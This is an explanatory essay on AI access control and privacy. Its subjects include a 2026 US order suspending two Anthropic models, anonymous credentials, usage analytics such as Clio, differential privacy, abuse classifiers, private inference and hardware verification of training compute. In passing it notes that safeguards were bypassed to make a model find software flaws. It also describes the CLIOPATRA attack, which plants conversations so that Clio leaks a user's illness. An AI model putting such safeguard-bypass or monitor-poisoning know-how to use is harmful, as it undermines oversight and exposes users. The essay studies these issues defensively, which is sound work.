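Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on computer security. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software.

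Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said only that this was necessary "to ensure compliance" and did not mention any difficulty in checking nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, attributes the shutdown both to a lack of time, because the order took effect immediately, and to the company having "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

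Anthropic disagreed with the order and had an interest in showing that it was unworkable, but its explanation is plausible. It had checked the identity of only a small share of its users, and many of the documents it accepts, such as most driving licences, do not show nationality. Even collecting a passport from every user would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee could reach the models indirectly, through a company's internal software or an automated agent that sends requests over the API. Anthropic would then see only the company's account.

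The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The new identity policy gives its publication date as 8 June, four days before the order, so the policy can hardly have been a response to the order. The Next Web nevertheless finds it difficult to separate the policy from Anthropic's conflict with the government. The order may have a greater effect on future policy. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which models those employees can access. An AI company that wants to avoid another shutdown has a reason to record the nationality of all its users in case a government asks for it.

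### Signing a token without seeing it

An American who wanted to keep using Fable 5 had to prove only one fact, but the usual proof, a passport, also shows a name, a birth date and a face. An anonymous credential is a signed token that proves a fact about its holder without revealing who the holder is. The cryptographer David Chaum described the basic technique, the blind signature, in 1982. He compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the signer never sees.

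Suppose Anna wants to prove to an AI company that she is over 18. An issuer, such as a passport office, has a public key made up of the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and a private exponent of 7. All results are remainders after division by 33.

1. Anna's phone picks a random serial number for her token, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It keeps both secret from the issuer.

2. The phone raises the blinding factor to the public exponent and multiplies the result by the serial number: 2³ × 5 = 40, which leaves 7. Anna sends the 7 to the issuer and shows her passport.

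3. The issuer confirms that Anna is over 18 and signs the 7 by raising it to the private exponent: 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28. It sends the 28 back.

4. The phone divides by the blinding factor: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is the issuer's signature on the serial number 5.

5. Anna gives the AI company the 5 and the 14. The company uses the public exponent to check them: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. The result matches the serial number, so the signature is valid.

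The method works because raising a number to the power of 3 and then to the power of 7 gives back the original number. Anna's phone mixed in 2³, and signing turns this back into 2, which the phone can then divide out.

The issuer has seen Anna's passport and the numbers 7 and 28. The AI company has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they cannot tell that the two pairs belong together, because other serial numbers fit the 7 equally well. A user with the serial number 10 and the blinding factor 16 would also have sent 7.

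In this example, anyone could find the private exponent by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so a real modulus has more than 600 digits. A forger could also choose the signature 14 first, cube it modulo 33 and present the result, 5, as a serial number. Real systems prevent this by signing a hash of the serial number. Since the issuer cannot read what it signs, it needs a separate key for each fact. A signature made with the "over 18" key proves only that the holder is over 18.

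The token hides Anna's name only if nothing else reveals it. If she pays for her subscription by card, the company can learn her name from the payment. Her network address or the contents of her questions may also identify her. If the issuer signed only Anna's token that morning, the first person to use a token that afternoon is probably Anna.

### Several facts in one credential

A separate key for each fact becomes awkward when a credential has to cover age, citizenship and profession. With selective disclosure, the holder shows only some of the facts in a single credential. In the simplest version, the issuer hashes each fact and signs the list of hashes. To prove her citizenship, Anna reveals that fact and the signed list, and the company checks that the fact's hash is on the list. The issuer has to add a random number to each fact before hashing it, because otherwise the company could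 hash all of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century and find Anna's.

Unlike the blind signature, this version could let two companies discover that they have the same customer by comparing records, because Anna shows the same signature every time. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Anna's phone proves that it holds a valid signature on a list that includes American citizenship, without showing the signature. It could also prove that she is over 18 without disclosing her birth date.

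### Limits, bans and borrowed credentials

AI companies also want to limit how much each customer can use their models, particularly to stop rivals from distilling them. An anonymous system can enforce such a limit. Anna's phone holds a secret number that belongs to her credential. For each question, the phone hashes the secret together with the company's name, the date and a counter that runs from 1 to 200, and proves that it did so correctly. This gives her 200 different tokens a day. If she tries to use one twice, the company recognizes the repeated token and rejects it. The company still cannot tell which of the other tokens are hers.

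If a rival wanted a million answers a day, it would need 5,000 credentials:

1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000

The figures are invented, but they show why a limit per person is much harder to get around than a limit per account, since opening another account takes only a new email address. Businesses that legitimately need millions of answers would have to verify as businesses, as OpenAI's larger customers may already have to.

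Bans are harder to enforce if every token looks different, because the company can reject a token Anna has already used but cannot recognise her next one. It also cannot see that five harmless questions from the same person over a week add up to a plan for an attack. One compromise is to leave the date and the counter out of the hash. Anna then has a different fixed pseudonym at each company. Each company can follow her activity there and ban her without knowing her name, but two companies cannot match her pseudonyms.

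The issuer may also need to cancel a credential, for example when someone steals the user's phone. It cannot publish the credential's serial number, because under a blind signature the issuer never saw that number. It can instead require each phone to prove that its credential is not on a list of cancelled ones, or make credentials expire after a short time, though honest users then have to renew them often.

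Cryptography can't prevent a user from lending a credential to someone else. The developers on OpenAI's forum had noticed this problem with passports, and anonymity makes it worse because an anonymous lender has less to fear. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, who designed an influential credential system in 2001, suggested linking all of a person's credentials, so that anyone who lends one has to lend the rest as well. If one of them gave access to a bank account, few people would lend any to a stranger. A hardware key like the one OpenAI requires for Daybreak stops people from copying the credential, so they can lend it to only one borrower at a time, but they can still hand over the device. Requiring a new selfie at each login would stop that too, but the system would then have to check users' faces again.

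### Personhood credentials

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, applies these ideas to a problem caused by AI. Programs can now write like people and pass many of the tests that websites use to keep them out, so one operator can pretend to be thousands of users. A personhood credential would prove only that its holder is a real person. The main requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to connect these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services work together.

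The first requirement means the issuer must check that it has not already given the person a credential. It could use government records or a biometric scan, so getting an anonymous credential can involve a very intrusive check. The proposal favours having several issuers, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person online. But this weakens the limit, because with five issuers, someone an AI company has banned could come back four times.

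A personhood credential also does not show that a person wrote a particular request. Anna could verify herself and then let a program use her account all day. This is normal on an API, where most requests come from software. The credential is therefore more useful to an AI company for counting customers than for blocking automated requests.

### The EU's age verification app

In July 2025 the European Commission presented a simpler form of this for the public, an app that lets people prove to a website that they are over 18, and began testing it with Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain. The user first proves their age to an issuer, for example with a national electronic identity. The issuer then sends the user's phone a set of signed statements that the holder is over 18, with no name or birth date, and the phone shows one of them to each website that asks.

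The Commission's technical specification recommends that issuers send 30 statements at a time and that phones use each only once, so that two websites cannot recognise the same person by the same signature. Someone who uses three statements a day would need a new set after ten days. Because the signatures are ordinary rather than blind, the issuer could recognise any statement it created if a website sent it back. Users therefore have to trust the issuer and the websites not to cooperate. The specification also provides for zero-knowledge proofs, which would remove this weakness.

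Critics point out that somebody still has to check an identity document. No credential can avoid this, because a signature is only as reliable as the check behind it. The app changes who checks the document and how often. At present, a person who verifies with both OpenAI and Anthropic shows a passport twice, and the images may end up with contractors the person did not choose. With the app, one issuer checks the document, and if that issuer is the state, it already knows the person's birth date. The privacy gain is smaller if the issuer is a private company that keeps its own copy. People without documents or a suitable phone are excluded in either case.

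The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, raised a different objection in 2025 in *Zero Knowledge Proofs Alone Are Not a Digital ID Solution to Protecting User Privacy*. A proof that reveals little does not stop websites from asking for more facts than they need, or from asking more often. Companies risk losing customers when they ask for a passport, if showing one is a nuisance. A proof that takes one tap removes this deterrent, so the law would have to limit what companies may ask.

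Someone verifying their identity with OpenAI or Anthropic today could not use the app, because both companies accept only physical documents, not digital IDs. Neither company gives a reason on its help page.

### When a company needs a name

AI companies do not need to know a user's name for most of the purposes they give for identity checks. The table groups these purposes by the minimum information a company would need.

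| Purpose | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Keeping out children | Proof that the user is over 18 |
| Obeying a ban on foreign nationals | Proof of citizenship |
| Limiting each person to one account | A pseudonym that stays the same at that company |
| Keeping out someone it has banned | The same pseudonym |
| Hearing an appeal from a flagged user | Proof that the person controls the account, and the account's history |
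| Relaxing safeguards for security work | Proof of qualifications and of permission to test the system; for organisations, usually a name |
| Obeying financial sanctions | A name, or an issuer's proof that the person is not on the current list |
| Helping to investigate a crime | A name |

Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans who used it directly if enough of them had already held a credential proving their citizenship. The credential would not have covered employees who used the model through their company's software. Their employer would have had to check their credentials and vouch for the result.

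Security work is the hardest case to classify. A certificate proves that a tester has the skill to attack a bank's systems, but a criminal needs the same skill. Permission from the bank is better evidence, but it covers only one bank for one period, so an AI company would have to check it again for every job. Requiring a real name makes up for some of this uncertainty, because a tester who abuses the model can lose a career or go to prison. Proof of qualifications and a permanent pseudonym might be enough for an individual on Anthropic's lowest tier, whose work is mostly defensive, but it would be reckless to help an anonymous user attack a power grid.

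The system that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya designed has an option that keeps the user anonymous to the company but lets a separate organisation recover the user's name under agreed conditions, such as a court order. An AI company could then offer stronger models to people it cannot identify and still help the police find a user who commits a crime. However, this depends on the separate organisation keeping to the conditions, and Luca's encryption had the same weakness.

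## Monitoring what AI models are used for

An AI company that has seen a user's passport still doesn't know what the user asks its models to do. It can find out by analysing conversations. One reason to do this is to learn how its users behave as a whole, for instance how many write software or ask about their health. The other is to find individual accounts used to cause harm.

A method that works for the first purpose can be useless for the second. In 2025 people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University. OpenAI bases its public statistics on a random sample of 100,000 messages a month:

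2.5 billion × 30 days = 75 billion messages

75 billion ÷ 100,000 = 750,000

Sampling one message in 750,000 is enough to measure the share of messages about health to within a fraction of a percentage point. But if someone sent ten messages about making a poison, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about 1 in 75,000. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the company separates messages from accounts before classifying them, so it would not learn who had sent the ten messages either. It also leaves out users it has banned, the people a safety team would most want to study.

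### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn about its users without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. Suppose Anna asks Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how to tell her boss at a 15-person bakery that she has diabetes.

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Anna's might become "asks for help telling an employer about a health condition".

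2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups, or clusters.

3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.

4. A second model looks at a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.

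5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

6. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues treated information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees, so the name of Anna's bakery should disappear. They tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final output. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

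Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because most of its steps depend on a model following instructions. Its designers accepted that each layer of privacy protection was imperfect and expected the next one to catch most of what it missed.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams use the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford group found people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Nobody could read the conversations to check Claude's answers, so mistakes were hard to catch. The researchers who evaluated the NHS contact tracing app had a similar problem.

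The mistakes can make misuse look more common than it is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. The cluster descriptions also sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions for writing them slightly favour clear descriptions of harm.

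Minimum group sizes also don't always hide small groups. Suppose a cluster has 100 conversations, and Clio reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, but hides the high-frustration category because it is too small. Anyone can still work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

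Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the three studies' results. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more determined attacker on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. The attacker already knew a few facts about a user and planted conversations in the data. Clio's summaries then sometimes revealed the user's illness, and the model that checked for private information missed the leaks. The attack worked on a smaller share of users when Clio analysed more conversations.

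Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because an outsider would not know when a study was collecting data or what questions it was meant to answer. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have this information. The Imperial audit doesn't settle the disagreement, because the auditors started from finished results and so couldn't plant anything.

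### A guarantee for statistics

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT sorted messages into fixed categories, whereas Clio writes free-text descriptions. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot by July 2025. They used about 1.1 million conversations, according to Harvard, and no member of the team saw what users had written. Software removed personal details before models categorized the messages. For some of the analysis, the researchers sent approved queries to a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. Fixed categories disclose less than free-text descriptions, but they can't reveal a kind of use that nobody thought to list.

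When OpenAI began publishing regular statistics in 2026, under the name Signals, it added differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, and it holds whatever the attacker already knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

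Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many conversations in a small town last week were about bankruptcy. There were 41 without Anna's and 42 with it. Before publishing the number, the company adds a random whole number to it. If it chooses δ = 0 and ε = 0.69, which makes e^ε equal to 2, it can add 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving each time. Say it publishes 43:

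With Anna's conversation: 42 + 1, probability 1/6

Without it: 41 + 2, probability 1/12

1/6 ÷ 1/12 = 2

The published number is twice as likely if Anna asked about bankruptcy as if she did not. No number the company could publish is more than twice as likely in one case as in the other. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that she had asked could therefore become at most 67% sure. At ε = 2 the neighbour could become 88% sure, and at ε = 25 almost certain.

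The random number typically shifts the count by about 2 in either direction, whether the true count is 42 or 42,000, so it hardly affects statistics about common topics but can hide a rare one completely. Differential privacy also cannot help to find a dangerous account, because a result that visibly changed with one user's conversations would break the guarantee. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, promise users of a Google system that even a question designed to single out one person would not reveal that person.

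A low ε gives weaker protection than it seems to if it applies to each message rather than each person. In the first version of Signals, OpenAI used ε = 2 for each message. If Anna sent ten messages about bankruptcy, the guarantee for all ten together could be as weak as ε = 20, which is almost no protection. In practice, the small sample protects her because it would rarely contain more than one of the ten. Google's system used ε = 1 for each user, which is a much stronger guarantee for someone who uses a product every day.

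Liu and colleagues at Google also built Urania, a differentially private alternative to Clio. Urania adds noise when it forms clusters of conversations and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

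Urania's privacy protection made its results less detailed. At the weakest privacy setting, with a total ε of about 17, Urania covered 72% of the topics that a simplified, non-private version of Clio found. At the strongest, with a total ε of about 5, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries in most comparisons but scored both versions very low. Annamalai and colleagues found that even a weak setting of differential privacy made their attacker's conclusions much less reliable. But a system that misses most topics would not meet the needs of a company that wants to spot new kinds of use.

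Differential privacy protects people from readers of the published results, but the company may still hold every conversation. Google's system also limits what the company can see. It analyses transcripts from Recorder, an app on Pixel phones, for users who have agreed to help improve it. The phone encrypts each transcript, and only approved, published software running in protected hardware can decrypt it. A model running there sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only the noisy totals. According to slides published by USENIX, a computing research association, the system was limited in June 2026 to ordinary processors, a small model and up to roughly 100,000 inputs at a time.

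### Finding the account that does harm

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, but with several privacy protections switched off. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these runs have no minimum cluster sizes and no final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and banned the accounts for working together to produce spam.

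Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it would probably miss a single case of extreme misuse. Companies look for such cases with classifiers, models that score messages or conversations for signs of a particular harm. A classifier can block an answer immediately or flag the conversation for a person to review.

Classifiers flag some harmless messages and miss some that they should flag. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers, they found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers had also often missed sexually explicit text that users asked to have translated. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce 250,000 false alarms daily. People can review only a fraction of those, and a reviewer who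 opens a flagged conversation also sees everything else the user wrote in it.

Reviewers can look back only at what the company has kept. Under its late 2025 policies, OpenAI normally kept records of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within the same period. Anthropic also removed deleted chats within 30 days, but if its classifiers flagged a conversation, it could keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it could keep those chats for five years.

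Some business customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company does not store their requests after answering them. A hospital or law firm may need this to protect its own clients. Even under these contracts, in 2025 Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI could keep an image that appeared to show child sexual abuse. A classifier can still block a dangerous request from such a customer, but investigators can't read the customer's earlier requests. Anthropic's safety runs of Clio left out trusted organisations with these contracts, so the company was relying on its judgement of these customers instead of monitoring what they did.

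Misuse is hardest to find when it is spread over many accounts. Ansari lists such misuse among the main threats from users. Each account can ask for something that looks harmless, and a company may see the purpose only by comparing accounts over a long period. If an operation lasts six months and the company keeps conversations for 30 days, the company can never see more than about a sixth of the evidence at once. By the time investigators identify one account, the records that would lead them to the others may be gone.

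This creates pressure to keep everyone's conversations for longer, because a company can't know in advance which ones it will need. Nearly all the extra records would belong to innocent people. A company could instead delete the text and keep only the classifiers' scores, or short summaries, for longer. That reveals less, but a user who wanted to dispute an old score could no longer show what the conversation was about.

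### When the operator cannot read the prompts

In private inference, a company runs a model on its own servers without being able to read what users send. Apple announced the best-known example, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software from a public list can read it. The servers delete the request after answering, and Apple's staff have no tools for inspecting the servers while they are running. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and a token based on blind signatures shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.

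Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google introduced Private AI Compute that November. Google says that only approved programs can run on its protected servers and that administrators cannot access them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reports that Microsoft sells private inference to businesses and that Anthropic has published a design for it.

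If the operator can't read the requests, it has to look for abuse somewhere else. The phone could check each request before encrypting it, but a user who controls the phone may be able to remove the check. People also object to software that inspects their own devices for a company. In 2021, Apple proposed checking iPhone users' photos for known images of child abuse before they reached its cloud storage, and it dropped the plan in 2022 after heavy criticism.

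A classifier could instead run next to the model inside the protected hardware and stop a dangerous answer without anyone reading the question. This would work well for a single obvious request but badly for misuse spread over many conversations, because servers that delete everything have no earlier conversations to compare. The servers could keep an encrypted score for each account, but they would then have to identify the account behind each request, which Apple's design deliberately prevents.

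The company also has to decide what leaves the protected hardware when the classifier finds something. If it releases the conversation to a reviewer, the operator can read some prompts, and how many depends on the classifier's settings. If it releases only a warning, the company has to ban people based only on the output of a program that makes mistakes. Publishing the classifier would let users see what it looks for, but it would also help people avoid detection. If the company keeps the classifier secret, users can't tell whether it looks for bioweapons or for criticism of the government.

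Some monitoring doesn't require reading the text of requests. A company that knows which account sent each request can notice an account sending a million a day, which may be enough to detect a rival copying its model. But it can't tell a chemistry student from a poisoner by counting requests. Private inference is therefore easier to justify for summarising messages or rewriting emails than for a frontier model that could help with a cyberattack.

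### Courts and police

A company that stores conversations may have to keep them or hand them over for reasons unrelated to safety. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted evidence that people used ChatGPT to obtain its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output records that it would otherwise have deleted, which included chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, for whom OpenAI had no records to preserve.

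OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep those it had already set aside. The parties then argued over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, because nearly all of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought that removing these details and applying the court's confidentiality rules protected users well enough. The rules limited who could see the chats, but a user may still be identifiable without a name if the conversation describes a baker with diabetes in a small village. The newspapers' lawyers and experts would receive the conversations themselves, whereas Clio's analysts see only descriptions of clusters.

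Conversations with a chatbot also don't have the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same federal court in New York, ruled that a defendant in a fraud case could not withhold documents he had made with Claude about his defence. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, so the defendant could not expect confidentiality.

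The dispute over reporting users to the police is about information a company has already found. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sent conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers, who could refer a case to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. In June 2025 it had banned an account for content about violence but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI told the Canadian government afterwards that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

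The case is a strong argument for a lower threshold, because OpenAI had found the right account eight months before the attack. But the threshold applies to everyone who writes about violence, including novelists and angry people who would never hurt anyone. Very few of them are planning an attack, so with a lower threshold the company would also report many people to the police who are not. Some users may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it might have persuaded to seek help. With private inference, the company could report a user only if its software released the conversation, or at least a warning and the user's identity.

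## Proving compliance without revealing the work

Private inference hides users' requests from the company that runs the model. Similar technology could let an AI developer prove compliance to a regulator without revealing how it did the work. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP without a licence. A developer that has stayed below the limit wants to prove it without showing anyone its model, training data or code, because these could leak to a competitor or a foreign government.

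The claim "no training run exceeded this limit" covers undeclared runs as well as declared ones, and evidence about a declared run cannot show that there was no other run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the two separately in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. For declared work, the verifier has to confirm that the developer produced its models as it says and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the verifier has to account for all use of the known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones.

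A hash of the training log is not enough even for declared work, because the developer could have hashed a false log. For stronger evidence, the developer can use hardware that reports which program it ran, supply a mathematical proof of the computation, or record the work as it happens and let the verifier re-run parts of it.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. It can also provide attestation, a signed statement about the program it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works when an outside organisation tests a model. Applied to a training run, the steps would be:

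1. As in a location check, each chip has a private key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The chip derives the private key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.

2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software before running it, from the firmware up to the training program. This is called measurement.

3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number shows that the report is new. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the program it expects.

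4. The developer sends its data to the enclave in encrypted form. The chip also encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys at the end.

5. The program trains the model, counts the operations and issues a signed receipt, such as "the model with this hash took less than 10^25 FLOP to train".

The verifier also needs to know what the expected program does. The program's developers can publish the source code and make sure it always builds to exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the program and compute its hash, and a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

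A developer may also want to keep some lines of its training code secret. Trask and colleagues would let the developer redact those lines if software confirmed that they used only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave.

Researchers have broken protected hardware with physical attacks, which its makers usually exclude from what they promise to resist.

### The tests with Anthropic and Google

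The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tried this method in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe it was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation involving two organisations. The trial put no secrets at risk because it used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. Staff wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and dataset, each organisation approved the code, and the enclave ran it.

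Writing and approving the code and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this waiting for the computers. They spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which could take much longer if the model were valuable and lawyers had to approve each step.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which the evaluators could not see the model's parameters and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a test to an exam, which is worthless if the student has seen the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts about subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used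 its own prompts about harmful content.

The test fell short of the design in two ways. First, Gemini's software contained proprietary components, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions, which AVERI knew and accepted. Second, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild every layer of the software to confirm its hash. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators had to place considerable trust in the company they were testing.

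### From one chip to a cluster

The Gemini test used a single H100. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. To attest to a run of that size, the enclaves on thousands of chips would have to identify one another, encrypt the traffic between them and combine their reports.

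In April 2026 Ansari, citing a 2025 source, wrote that protected computing did not yet work across several AI chips. That is no longer true of Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. It encrypts every connection inside the rack, and VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform to protect all of these parts together. Nvidia said in summer 2026 that production was ramping up. Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's protected computing, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

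A rack is still much smaller than a training cluster:

16,384 ÷ 72 ≈ 228 racks

The newer chips are faster, so a run like Llama's would need fewer of them, but it would still span many racks. Nvidia has presented a version that works across several machines. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues still described large clusters as the next milestone for evaluations.

### Chips that cannot work unobserved

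A receipt covers only the work that a developer chooses to do in an enclave. The developer could switch the protection off for a forbidden run and never ask for a receipt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would prevent this. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and everything entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through that processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the private key that signs the reports and could also destroy the chip.

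The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their counts into a single statement that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact figure. They could also show that no run on those chips had exceeded the limit, which a receipt for one run cannot do.

The same device could enforce rules, for example by halting a large run unless the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they received a software update every few months, and that a group of states could control the rules in those updates. A state outside the group would see this as a kill switch, a concern China raised about Nvidia's H20. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design for anyone to audit, but this would not give such a state a vote on the rules.

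Nobody knows how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

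### Zero-knowledge proofs

The zero-knowledge proofs that could confirm a user's age without a birth date can also confirm that someone carried out a computation correctly. The developer needs no special chip for this, but it does need a great deal of extra computing. To prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, it would take three steps:

1. Commitment: the developer publishes a hash that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.

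2. Proof: it runs the model, writes the computation as a very large set of equations, and generates evidence that they all hold for the committed parameters.

3. Check: the verifier tests this evidence against the hash, the question and the answer, without seeing the parameters.

The check can be much faster than the computation because a few random tests expose almost any error. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the developer multiplies

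A = (1 2 / 3 4) and B = (5 6 / 7 8)

where the slash separates the rows. The correct product is (19 22 / 43 50), but the developer reports C = (19 22 / 43 51). The verifier picks two random numbers, 3 and 5, and multiplies them by B, then by A:

B: 5×3 + 6×5 = 45 and 7×3 + 8×5 = 61

A: 1×45 + 2×61 = 167 and 3×45 + 4×61 = 379

It also multiplies them by the developer's C:

C: 19×3 + 22×5 = 167 and 43×3 + 51×5 = 384

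If C were right, the two results, 379 and 384, would be equal, so the developer made a mistake or lied. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while this check takes 300 million. The verifier has to see the matrices to run this check, but zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to hidden numbers. They usually derive the random choices from a hash of the commitments, so the developer cannot prepare for those choices.

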